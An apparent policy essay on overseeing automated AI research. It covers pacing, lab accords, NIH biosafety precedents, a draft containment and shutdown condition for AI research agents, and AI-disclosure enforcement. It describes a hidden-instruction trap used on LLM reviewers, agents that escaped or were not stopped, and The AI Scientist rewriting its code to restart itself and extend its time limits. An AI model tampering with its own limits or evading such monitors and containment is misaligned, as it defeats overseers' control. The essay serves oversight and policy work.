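After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei calls this an experiment and wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. He compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

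The more a new model would speed up research, the more progress a company loses by waiting to use it. Staff can still use the previous model during the wait, so the company loses only the new model's advantage. If the new model would make research 20% faster, a 14-day wait sets the company back about two days, and a 90-day wait sets it back 15. If it would double the speed, the losses are seven days and 45 days.

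A wait also limits how often the loop can repeat. In the example from Chan and colleagues, software quality first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes less time. If every doubling requires a new model, a 90-day wait exceeds the doubling time from the third doubling onward. A 14-day wait exceeds it only from the tenth, when progress is already more than ten times as fast as at the start. A 14-day wait is therefore long enough to test the procedure but far too short to prevent an explosion.

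The exemption for safety work is the weak point. A better way to train a model to follow instructions may make it both safer and more useful, and Anthropic decides whether that counts as safety work. An agent could spend the two weeks on work classified as safety and still produce most of what a capabilities team needs.

### How pacing became company policy

Employees of AI companies called for pacing in a letter in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face breach. Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of automated AI development, usually once it crosses a stated threshold. Amodei (2026) argued for it on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, because AI's growing role in building AI had drastically sped up progress since the summer and because the breach had shown what a badly aligned swarm of agents will do. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as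 badly aligned, could take over the entire internet.

Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. Today's models are capable enough to be worth studying. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

His plan has three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Embedded evaluators would have "employee-like access" to a company. They would check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents,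 and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Banks already work with supervisors who sit among their staff.

By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. METR's study of acceleration was a separate project that started earlier. Thezvi thinks evaluators at both companies get less access than promised, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. Ordinary employees know their company's secrets, so a company that gives evaluators the same access has to trust them as much as it trusts its staff.

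The White House adopted a weaker version. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes. Each company promises four layers of control:

- internal monitoring of its models during training and deployment, including whether they break into other systems;
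- a team that checks whether the monitoring works;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord would have been useful at OpenAI in June, when an alert about the agents did not lead to a stop. But the areas it names are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and it does not limit the pace of research. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also creates no common auditor and prescribes no testing method. A company could hire an evaluator, give it little access and still keep its promise. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point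 AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the accord does say that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) asks for legislation that goes much further. The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and the waiting period, and would block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

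### Moving resources instead of stopping work

The Institute for Progress, a think tank that works on innovation policy, proposes that pacing begin only when AI research crosses an agreed threshold. Resources would then move from making AI more capable to making it safe, or to spreading existing AI.

Unlike a pause, this proposal would let capability research continue with less computing. Suppose a developer gives safety 6% of its research computing, as Anthropic did in July, and must raise that share to 25% once it crosses the threshold. Safety research would get about four times as much computing, while capability research would drop from 94% to 75%, a cut of about one-fifth. No computers would stand idle, and the developer could reverse the shift if the acceleration turned out to be a false alarm. This makes the proposal much easier to accept than a pause while the measurements are as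 uncertain as METR's.

Spreading existing AI would bring hospitals and small firms useful tools that they don't yet use, and it would earn the developer money. But the developer could spend that money on racing faster once the restriction ended. A rule that rewarded wider use could also conflict with other precautions, such as Anthropic's decision to hold back new models because it can't yet detect misuse well enough.

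The proposal also needs someone to decide what counts as safety research. A developer under pressure to reach 25% could get there just by relabelling work that serves both safety and capabilities as safety research. Anthropic now counts such work as capability work.

### Do voluntary limits survive competition?

The usual argument against voluntary delays is that a developer that slows down takes the whole loss but shares the benefit with everyone, so it will either abandon the delay or fall behind and leave less careful companies in the lead. Amodei says American developers are usually a few months apart at most and usually lead Chinese developers by no more than a year, according to WPXI. If Anthropic lost the full six weeks, it would give up half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but the world might gain only a few days because the rival would keep working.

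Events this autumn mostly support the argument. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic also kept selling, launching Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed pacing but said research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back what they had developed. Holding back finished work in this way would leave automated research unaffected.

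The other side also has some evidence. Anthropic held back an earlier Mythos model from February to June and, by Amodei's account, probably gave up a good part of a several-month lead. Its share price rose almost 16% on the day he announced the training delay. An index provider was adding the stock that day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, but they clearly didn't panic. Amodei also argues that competition for staff spreads good practices, because companies become more interested in a practice when recruits tell them they chose Anthropic for it. OpenAI's quick promise on evaluators fits this account. Evaluators are a relatively small burden on a developer, though, and there is less sign of anyone copying the delay.

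Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". The reply to the competition argument is therefore that rivals should slow down together, because if both lose six weeks, neither gains on the other. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support for his September plan. But antitrust law exists to prevent agreements like one among competitors to develop products more slowly, and Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination would need government support. Trump has refused to back a slowdown.

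A law would solve the antitrust problem and bind companies that never volunteered. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that it would put too much trust in the regulator, and that large developers with many lawyers would end up writing the rules. This is a fair warning about how to draft a law, but it is less convincing as a defence of the present situation, because those developers already write the rules, without a regulator.

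Any agreement also needs verification, which is much easier for some promises than others. Pretraining a frontier model occupies a huge number of chips for weeks or months, so an inspector with access to a data centre's job records and electricity use could probably notice a forbidden run. A waiting period is harder to verify because the model already exists and staff may use it for safety work, so the inspector has to find out what thousands of agents are working on. A cap on the speed of progress is the hardest to verify, because the inspector needs honest scores from unreleased models and a baseline that both sides accept.

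Those difficulties are greatest between countries. The United States and China have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes, but each side will report only what it chooses to. Amodei wants to seek cooperation with China while keeping export controls on chips. He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his September plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Thezvi asks Amodei to say whether he would want a pause if every relevant country joined, which would show how much of his objection is about China.

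An agreement to pause large training runs looks more realistic than one on the speed of research, because that speed is hard to measure. METR had an invitation, 11 weeks and regular help from two of Anthropic's best-informed researchers on the subject, which is more help than inspectors from a rival state would get, and it still couldn't rule out a speed-up as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

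## Biology's funding rules as a model for research funders

A research funder can impose safety rules without relying on companies' goodwill or new laws, by refusing to pay anyone who won't follow them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, has done this for genetic engineering for about 50 years. The recipient accepts the rules along with the money, much like terms in a contract, and the funder can stop paying if the recipient breaks them.

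### The recombinant DNA rules

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Some worried that an altered microbe might escape and spread disease. In 1974 they called for a voluntary halt to the riskiest experiments, and in February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California to work out how to resume safely. They decided to match the strength of containment to the estimated danger. The NIH turned this principle into guidelines in 1976 and has amended them more than twenty times since 1994, far more often than Congress would revise a statute.

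The current version (NIH, 2024) sorts organisms into four risk groups. Those in group 1 don't make healthy adults ill, while those in group 4 are likely to cause serious or fatal disease that usually has no treatment. Laboratories have four corresponding levels of containment. The researcher makes the first risk assessment, which the NIH calls "ultimately a subjective process", and a local biosafety committee then makes its own.

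The committee needs at least five members. Two must have no other tie to the institution and represent the surrounding community, and nobody may help approve a project they work on or have a financial stake in. If the guidelines don't cover an experiment, the committee can't approve it until the NIH has set a containment level. AI developers could usefully adopt this default. In June, OpenAI's staff let the test continue when they encountered a situation that no rule covered.

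Institutions must report significant accidents and violations to the NIH within 30 days. They must report some exposures immediately, including possible exposures at the two highest containment levels. If an institution breaks the rules, the NIH can suspend or end funding for the project and for all other recombinant DNA research there. It can also require the institution to get NIH approval for each new project.

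The rules also cover some privately funded work. A university with one NIH grant for recombinant DNA work has to apply them to all such work on its premises, including a project that a drug company pays for. A company that takes no NIH money is only encouraged to comply, and the NIH offers to protect its trade secrets if it does.

Institutions' compliance is hard to judge because they write the incident reports themselves. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that mishaps at two government laboratories in 2014, one with anthrax and one with bird flu, suggested that even highly respected institutions fell well short on safety. In the same article, the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch blames human mistakes for repeated accidents and worries much less about the engineering. Outsiders can now see a little more because committees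 must post online the minutes of meetings held after May 2025, according to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*.

In August the NIH published a draft of a broader policy to replace the guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend the rules to natural disease-causing organisms and toxins, and to every institution that gets any NIH money. Each institution would need NIH approval of a written assurance every four years, according to a comparison by NIH (2026). Institutions would no longer report minor accidents to the NIH, such as a scratch from a laboratory animal at a low containment level, but they would have to post every report on a public website. That seems a good trade, because federal staff would read fewer trivial reports, and journalists and neighbours could check whether an institution ever reports anything. The policy would start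 six months after the final version appears, so it can't apply before April 2027.

### The gain-of-function pause and what replaced it

The second case is closer to a ban. Gain-of-function research makes a pathogen more dangerous, for example more contagious, to learn how it might evolve. On 17 October 2014, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for projects that it could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more easily spread among them through the air. An agency head could make an exception for work urgently needed for public health or national security. The government also asked privately funded scientists to pause voluntarily, but could not force them to.

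The pause was to last until officials adopted a new policy. They expected this to take less than a year, but it took 38 months. The NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a framework for reviewing such projects before funding them. The Sanders-Casar and Khanna bills would likewise restrict AI research until officials finish writing rules, and judging by this precedent, those restrictions could last much longer than the sponsors expect.

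The pause initially stopped 21 projects, 10 of which later received funding through exemptions. Some researchers waited years. According to HHS, the pause affected two projects that had passed scientific review in 2013. Their funder moved the money to safer work under the same grants. HHS reviewed the original plans in 2018 and found them acceptable with changes, and the funder released money for them in 2019.

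HHS lists only one other project that went through the new review. Perhaps very few scientists proposed such work, but HHS saw only the projects that funding agencies chose to refer, so the low count could also mean that the agencies were lenient. U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group critical of the NIH, accuses it of such leniency during the pause itself. The group's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes an internal committee in 2016 that relied on assumptions instead of checking a risky proposal further. The group is not neutral, but the process did have a weakness, because the agency that wanted to fund the science also decided whether the restriction applied to it.

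In 2024 the government wrote a stricter policy that was due to start on 6 May 2025. The day before it was due to start, President Trump signed an executive order that superseded it. The NIH stopped accepting applications for "dangerous" gain-of-function research on 7 May, according to its *Implementation Update*. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that two days later no other agency had told institutions what to do, although institutions had already prepared for the 2024 policy. In June the NIH suspended existing projects, including collaborations it did not fund.

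The replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and requires a single review body to examine any project that might fall into that category before an agency funds it. The policy calls this body independent, but the funding agencies set it up, so it is more independent of the researchers than of the government.

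Enforcement is much tougher than in 2014:

- Lead researchers must state in writing whether their proposal falls under the policy, and their institution must certify that the statement is true.
- The review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that say "no" each year.
- If a funded project unexpectedly turns into banned research, the researcher must stop at once and tell the funder within 24 hours.
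- A violation can cost the researcher and the institution all federal money for life sciences for up to five years.

The last penalty is probably the most effective, because a university that could lose all its biology grants over one laboratory's false statement has a strong reason to check that laboratory itself. The policy also requires recipients to confirm that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay, a term from the False Claims Act. Under that law, anyone who knowingly obtains federal money through a material falsehood can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. Insiders can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, which gives a laboratory technician a reason to report false statements.

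Institutions that receive federal life sciences money must also look for this kind of research among their privately funded projects and report it every year. Institutions that receive no such money are "strongly encouraged" to do the same, and may lose eligibility for future grants and contracts if they don't. The government concedes in a footnote that stopping all such research would take a new law.

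Both pauses have dragged on because officials stopped the work before they had built the system for reviewing it. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the suspended projects on hold until the review body and detailed guidance exist. These were due on 18 October and 17 November, but neither seems to have appeared by early December, 18 months after the suspensions. Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research* reports the American Society for Microbiology's warning that the restrictions could weaken the country's response to outbreaks, but nobody can yet measure any such loss.

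The new policy mentions the risks of AI but does not ban its use in hazardous projects, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). If an AI agent designs a more contagious virus on a computer, the policy applies only when someone proposes to make the virus, unless the work involves a foreign country or organisation of concern. A White House group will monitor the field.

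### Honest applications and dangerous research

Most funders' rules on AI so far concern honesty. In July 2025 the NIH announced that it would no longer treat applications substantially developed by AI as the applicants' own original ideas. If it detects such AI use after making an award, it can refer the case for possible research misconduct and suspend or end the grant. The NIH also limited each lead researcher to six applications a year, after one had submitted more than 40 in a single round. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation only encouraged applicants to say how they had used generative AI. Wellcome and other British funders, including charities, agreed the same year that applicants should acknowledge any AI-generated material.

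These rules protect fair competition and reviewers' time, but they have almost nothing to do with dangerous research. A scientist could break the NIH rule by letting a chatbot draft a proposal about the diet of mice, but would comply with it if they personally wrote every word of a proposal to let a thousand AI agents train new models unsupervised. To find out about a project like that, a funder has to ask what the agents will do, what they can connect to and who is watching them.

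Rules for publicly funded computing come a little closer to biology's. In November 2025 an executive order launched the Genesis Mission, under which the Department of Energy is to build a national research platform with AI agents that automate scientific work. The order calls for cybersecurity standards and access checks for outside collaborators. These measures mainly protect the platform from people and don't specify who may stop an agent that misbehaves, or whom the operator must tell.

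### A draft condition for AI research agents

Suppose a university group wants 50 AI agents to design and run experiments on training small language models. The agents use a commercial model that its developer hosts, and they work on the university's shared computers. A funder could attach this condition to the grant:

1. The condition covers every project at the institution, whoever pays for it, in which AI agents help build or test AI systems and can start training runs or use the internet without a person approving each action.
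2. The agents may work only in the environment described in an approved plan. The institution must block all outside connections that the plan doesn't list, and keep logs where the agents can't alter them. Before the work starts, and after any major change to the model or the environment, someone from outside the project must test whether an agent could get out.
3. The institution must name a person and a deputy who can each stop all the agents without asking anyone. One of the two must be reachable whenever agents are running.
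4. If an agent makes an unauthorised connection, the named person must stop the agents immediately. The institution must tell the funder and anyone affected within 24 hours of discovering it, and send a full report within 30 days.
5. The agents may restart only after a committee, with at least two members from outside the institution, has confirmed the repair in writing.
6. If the institution breaks these rules, the funder may suspend the grant or require advance approval for all such projects there. The condition expires after three years unless the funder renews it and publishes its reasons.

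Most of these rules come from biology. The 24-hour notice is in the July 2026 policy, and the outside members and sanctions are in the recombinant DNA guidelines. The restart rule and the expiry date are additions, because the lack of a firm end caused problems in the biology pauses.

A full air gap is impossible in this project because the commercial model runs on its developer's servers and the agents have to reach it. The plan would list that one connection and require all others to be blocked. To stop the agents, the named person has to cancel the group's access to the model and then shut down the programs the agents have already started, which would otherwise keep running.

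A university would resent this paperwork for every student with a coding assistant. Biology avoids the problem by varying the approval with the risk, and AI research could do the same:

| Approval needed | In biology | Possible equivalent for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | Experiments that pose no significant risk | A coding assistant whose changes a person checks |
| Notice to the committee at the start | Work with harmless microbes | Agents that test code on one sealed machine |
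| Committee approval first | Work with disease-causing organisms | Agents that can start training runs or use the internet |
| Committee and funder approval first | Copying genes for extremely potent toxins | Hacking tests, or agents without their normal safeguards |

The draft condition would apply to the last two rows. Speed matters more in AI research than in biology. The new federal review body for gain-of-function research has 90 days to examine a proposal, and an AI model might be out of date by the end of a review that long. It would be better for the committee to approve an environment for any model up to a stated level of capability.

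### Could a funder check it?

The power to stop the agents is the easiest part to check. An inspector can phone the named person at night without warning, ask for a shutdown, and look at the university's computing records 15 minutes later. If any of the agents' jobs are still running, the project fails the check.

The funder can only partly check containment. It can read the results of the escape test and compare the project's logs with those of the university's firewall, which the research group doesn't control. Like any check of a test environment, these would catch an open connection more reliably than an unknown flaw.

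Incident reports are harder to check, since a project with no reports may be either safe or careless. The inspector could deliberately trigger a harmless unauthorised connection and see whether a report arrives within 24 hours. This test wouldn't reveal agents that a researcher runs on a private cloud account and pays for with other money. The funder has to rely on insiders to report such hidden work and on the penalty for lying to deter it.

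The cost looks manageable. Inspecting a quarter of a funder's 400 such projects each year, at two days each, would take 200 working days, or about one full-time inspector. A three-year project would have a 58% chance of at least one inspection (1 − 0.75³). If each inspection had a 50% chance of catching a persistent violation, the chance of catching it within three years would be about 33%. That risk would worry a university that could lose its other grants, but it probably wouldn't stop a researcher who is determined to cheat.

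The inspector would have to be a capable engineer, and funders would compete with AI companies to hire one. Universities would also need staff on call at all hours, although two people could cover many projects.

### Reaching developers that don't need grants

The main limit of funding rules is that the leading AI developers are privately financed, so no grant condition would have applied to OpenAI's tests in July. There are four ways round the problem.

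**Institution-wide conditions** work well for universities, which can't easily give up public money. In principle they could also bind companies, since the July 2026 policy counts corporations as research institutions. But a frontier developer with $500 million in revenue would turn down a $5 million grant rather than accept inspections of all its research. The law also limits these conditions. In 2013 the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that required groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution to receive money for fighting HIV, because the government may not use funding to control speech outside the programme it pays for. A condition about containment should be fairly safe from such a challenge, but one that stopped a university from publishing its privately funded research might not be.

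Funders also have to use this power fairly. The NIH ended more than 2,500 grants between March and June 2025, and judges ordered it to reverse some of the cuts, according to *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research* in Becker's Hospital Review. Written criteria and a right of appeal would make a safety condition easier to defend in court and harder to use against a university the government dislikes.

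**Shared computing** offers the tightest control, because whoever owns the machines can set the network rules, see every job and stop it directly. The National AI Research Resource, a US programme that gives academics computing power, would be a good place to try the draft condition. The condition would also reach small companies that need public machines, but not the largest developers, which have their own data centres or rent from cloud companies.

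**Partnerships** could extend the rules to a developer's staff when they work with a university or a government laboratory. The NIH's 2025 suspension set a precedent by covering collaborations that the NIH didn't fund. But the rules would cover only the joint project, and a frontier developer would do nearly all of its research outside such projects.

**Procurement** is the only one of these routes that could plausibly reach a developer's internal research. Governments buy AI models, and a purchase contract could require the seller to contain the agents that help build those models, name someone who can stop them, and admit inspectors. The July 2026 biology policy already puts its terms into research contracts as well as grants. A developer with enough private customers could still refuse the business. Anthropic kept growing and sold shares to the public after the Pentagon blacklisted it.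 An agency that depends on a model would also hesitate to cancel the contract over a missed report. Procurement would have more force if Congress required the same terms in every federal AI contract, because a developer that refused them would lose the whole government as a customer, and no single agency could waive them to keep its favourite model.

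## Journals and conferences: disclosing AI use in published research

Most researchers want to publish, including many who don't depend on grants, so journals and conferences also have some power over how scientists use AI. Since 2023 they have used that power mainly to require authors to disclose help from AI.

### What authors must disclose

Springer Nature, the publisher of *Nature*, grades AI use by risk. The *Springer Nature journal policies* (August 2026) allow authors to use AI for low-risk tasks such as polishing language or removing duplicate data. If AI suggests experiments or finds patterns in data, a person must check the work and the authors must disclose it. Authors may not present AI's hypotheses or conclusions as human ones, or let AI supply a study's core reasoning without disclosure. Under the publisher's *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers*, authors describe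 AI's part in the research in the methods section and add a declaration at the end of the paper, which also covers copy-editing by AI.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) writes recommendations that many medical journals follow. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* calls for disclosure in both the cover letter and the paper. *Science* lets authors use AI for writing if they declare it, according to He and Bu's *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (2025).

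Conferences matter more than journals for research on AI itself, because computer scientists publish much of their best work there. The three leading ones in machine learning are ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, which covers its 2027 conference, has the most detailed rules. Every paper must include a section disclosing whether AI proposed hypotheses, designed experiments, implemented methods, supplied critical ingredients of a proof or interpreted results. ICLR recommends disclosure for brainstorming, drafting text and editing code, but doesn't require it. The two lists overlap because implementing a method usually means writing code, so an author could avoid the required disclosure by describing that work as editing code.

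The NeurIPS (2026) main-track handbook requires much less. Authors have to describe agents or language models only if they are an important, original or non-standard part of the method, and needn't mention basic coding help. This rule will probably require less disclosure each year, because automation that is unusual today will soon be standard.

arXiv, a site where mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists post papers before peer review, expects authors to report significant use of generative AI in the way their field reports other methods.

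| | Where authors disclose AI use | What can happen to violators |
|---|---|---|
| Springer Nature | Methods section and a declaration at the end | Editors refer the case to the publisher's research integrity process |
| ICMJE | Cover letter and the paper | Corrective action, and sometimes a finding of misconduct |
| ICLR | Submission form and a mandatory section | Rejection without full review |
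| NeurIPS main track | Description of the experiments, if the use is important or unusual | Loss of publication status and a report to the authors' institutions |
| arXiv | The paper, if the use is significant | A one-year suspension for posting unchecked AI output |

Springer Nature, the ICMJE, NeurIPS and arXiv refuse to accept an AI system as an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* reserves authorship for individuals who made a significant contribution. He and Bu mention an exception, a Stanford conference for research by AI agents, where the first author has to be an AI.

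### How many authors comply

Two Peking University researchers, He and Bu, compared these rules with what authors do. In January 2025 they looked up the AI policies of 5,114 leading journals. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 1,529 had no identifiable policy, 27 banned AI and two allowed it without disclosure. By October nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

Researchers estimated how much AI-generated text appeared in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers from January 2021 to June 2025. They modeled the wording of large groups of papers as a mixture of typical human and typical AI writing, then found the proportions that best fit each group. The estimated share of AI text rose sharply from 2023, and its growth did not differ significantly between journals with and without AI policies.

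He and Bu also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found only 76 (about 0.1%) that disclosed using AI to help with writing. The disclosure rate reached 0.43% by the first quarter of 2025, but they estimate that about 40 papers used AI for each one that disclosed it. That would put actual use at roughly 17%.

The 40:1 ratio is approximate. The search covered only methods and acknowledgments sections, so it missed disclosures elsewhere, such as in cover letters. The word-based estimate can't distinguish light polishing from whole paragraphs written by a chatbot, and it may count the style of non-native English speakers as AI writing. He and Bu also didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, so some rules may have been too new to have any effect. Correcting for these problems could shrink the gap but probably wouldn't eliminate it.

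About two-thirds of the disclosures came from journals with AI policies, which made up about 70% of the journals. Unless those journals publish an unusually small share of the papers, requiring disclosure seems to have had little effect on who disclosed.

Medical journals have found higher disclosure rates at submission. According to Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026), two research letters found that 3.3% to 5.7% of authors submitting to the JAMA Network and BMJ journals disclosed using AI. That is roughly ten times He and Bu's latest figure, though probably still an undercount. Asking authors when they submit may work better than relying on them to disclose AI use in the paper, but the fields and dates differ too much to be sure.

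All of these figures concern manuscript preparation. If agents design and run the experiments and a person then writes the paper, its wording may contain no sign of AI use.

### How detection works, and why punishment is hard

Organisers have tried three kinds of evidence: writing style, hidden instructions and invented references.

NeurIPS used writing style to check for AI use in its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results. Humans had to write these papers and could use AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. The organisers checked all 969 submissions with Pangram, a commercial detector (NeurIPS, 2026). Pangram divides a paper into passages, estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text, and flags those above 0.75. A paper's score is the share of its passages that Pangram flags.

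With the default passages of 250 to 350 words, 28% of the submissions scored 100%. One AI-written paragraph could be enough to flag a whole passage, so the organisers switched to passages of about 100 words. This made the test fairer but less able to detect AI text. When the organisers tried it on ten papers written by ChatGPT, only seven scored 90% or more.

The organisers rejected 178 papers. For another 123, they gave authors a chance to prove that they had followed the rule. The authors had to provide a version history with one draft from before AI's edits and one from just after, and show that AI had added no new substance. NeurIPS expects audit trails like this to become normal.

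Even a good detector can wrongly flag many papers when most authors follow the rules. Suppose 5% of 20,000 submissions break a rule, and a detector catches 90% of those but flags 1% of the others. It would correctly flag 900 papers and wrongly flag 190, so about one in six of the flagged papers would have broken no rule. NeurIPS cites audits that found a false alarm rate below 0.1% for the detector Pangram, which would reduce the 190 to fewer than 20. But the organisers' own tests of different kinds of editing used only ten samples.

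In 2026, ICML used hidden instructions to catch reviewers who used language models after agreeing not to use AI at all. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The organisers put text in each paper that a language model would read but a human wouldn't see. The hidden text was an instruction to include two phrases in the review, chosen at random from a list of 170,000. The chance of picking any particular pair is less than one in ten billion, so a review containing both phrases was very strong evidence that a language model had been used. People also checked every match by hand.

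This method found 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. ICML then rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewer, usually one of the authors, had broken the agreement. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of even one wrongful flag among all the reviews at 0.0001. But the method misses some cases, because most models followed the hidden text more than 80% of the time in tests but not always, and a reviewer could avoid detection by rewriting the output or removing the instruction. The trick was publicly known for almost the whole review period, and the organisers acknowledge that they may have caught only the most careless reviewers.

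Invented references are the easiest evidence to explain to an author. For its 2026 conference, ICLR (2026) automatically compared the references in submissions with several databases. The system often made mistakes, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so the organisers rejected a flagged paper only after at least three people had examined it, and authors could then appeal. ICLR had also warned that it would reject papers that used AI extensively without disclosing it, but it enforced its AI rules mostly by looking for invented references and flagging AI-written reviews.

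arXiv sets a similarly high standard of proof. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that a suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence" of AI fabrication, such as a non-existent citation or a leftover note from the model. After a year the author can ask to return, and may first have to submit work that has passed peer review elsewhere. The restriction typically ends after three such papers. That is a clearer path back than the AI Kill Switch Act would give a developer. Even so, the experts in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) doubt that arXiv can police this at scale, and Sigurðsson says that detection tools soon go out of date.

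Punishing violations is hard because strong evidence is mostly available only against careless people, and relying on weaker evidence would also convict innocent ones. Punishment can also hurt co-authors who did nothing wrong, as ICML's rejections probably did. Human checks reduce the errors but take time. *First Editorial of 2026* (Phelan, 2026) reports that Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, similarly finds that AI tools that look for errors in papers require more human effort, because people have to evaluate their output.

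### A paper by an automated research system

Chris Lu, Cong Lu and colleagues described The AI Scientist in *Nature* in March 2026. The Tokyo company Sakana AI developed the system with university researchers. It proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiments and writes the paper. The team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025 to see whether they could pass peer review.

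ICLR's leaders and the workshop's organisers cooperated with the test, and a university ethics board approved it. The reviewers knew that three of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which three. One of the AI system's papers, which reported that a training technique had failed to help, received scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance. The team then withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

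This is weaker evidence of AI's ability than the headline result suggests. People chose the three papers from a larger set, two of the three fell short of acceptance, and workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference. It is still a good model for disclosure, because the organisers knew all the facts, while the reviewers knew enough to be alert but couldn't mark a paper down for its origin.

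A fully automated study has no obvious place under today's rules. If an AI did all the work, no individual made the significant contribution that ICML requires of an author. Springer Nature forbids AI to replace scholarly judgement, whether or not the authors disclose it. Someone who wanted to publish such a study in one of these venues would have a reason to exaggerate how much of the work people did.

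### The spanning tree paper

On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that finds a minimum spanning tree in linear time without making random choices, solving a problem that had been open for decades. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, and linear time means that the work grows in proportion to the network's size. The three researchers wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying the result.

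The disclosure is unusually frank and would satisfy ICLR's rule on ingredients of proofs. Whether it would satisfy Springer Nature is less clear. The publisher forbids *undisclosed* use of AI for core reasoning, which implies that disclosed use may be acceptable, but it also bars AI from determining a paper's conclusions. An editor could reasonably argue that the proof determines the conclusion here and that the humans who checked it supplied the judgement.

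Readers can check a theorem's proof themselves, so they need disclosure of AI use mainly to know whom to credit. In an experimental paper, they usually can't see the failed runs, and an agent might have invented a result or chosen the most flattering one. Disclosure therefore matters more for judging the accuracy of experimental work, such as the kind The AI Scientist does.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who discussed the spanning tree paper on his blog, says that such use of AI has become standard in his field. If so, disclosing that AI had the main ideas will soon do little to distinguish one paper from another. It would still be useful to disclose details such as how many attempts the model made and how much guidance people gave it.

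### Credit, accuracy and safety

Like funders' rules on AI-written applications, these rules do very little to limit risky automation. A group whose agents could start training runs with open internet access would comply with ICLR's rules as long as it disclosed that AI had designed the experiments.

In 2024, an early version of The AI Scientist edited its own code so that the program kept restarting itself. In other runs, it tried to extend the time limit on its experiments instead of making them faster. The developers reported this voluntarily and recommended isolating the system. ICLR's current list would require them to disclose that AI had implemented the methods, but not that it had tampered with its limits.

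NeurIPS comes closest to a safety rule. Under its code of ethics, researchers should consider whether their technology could injure people, create security vulnerabilities or cause serious accidents. Ethics reviewers can comment on a paper, and the programme chairs can reject it in extreme cases. But the code's section on harm from the research process covers only human participants and data. It was written for research by people and does not address agents that might leave a test environment.

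Better disclosure could still help safety indirectly. If thousands of papers reported which tasks AI had done, outsiders could track the spread of automation in academic research without relying on a few companies' figures. ICLR hopes its mandatory disclosure sections will give researchers this kind of information.

### Making publication depend on safety

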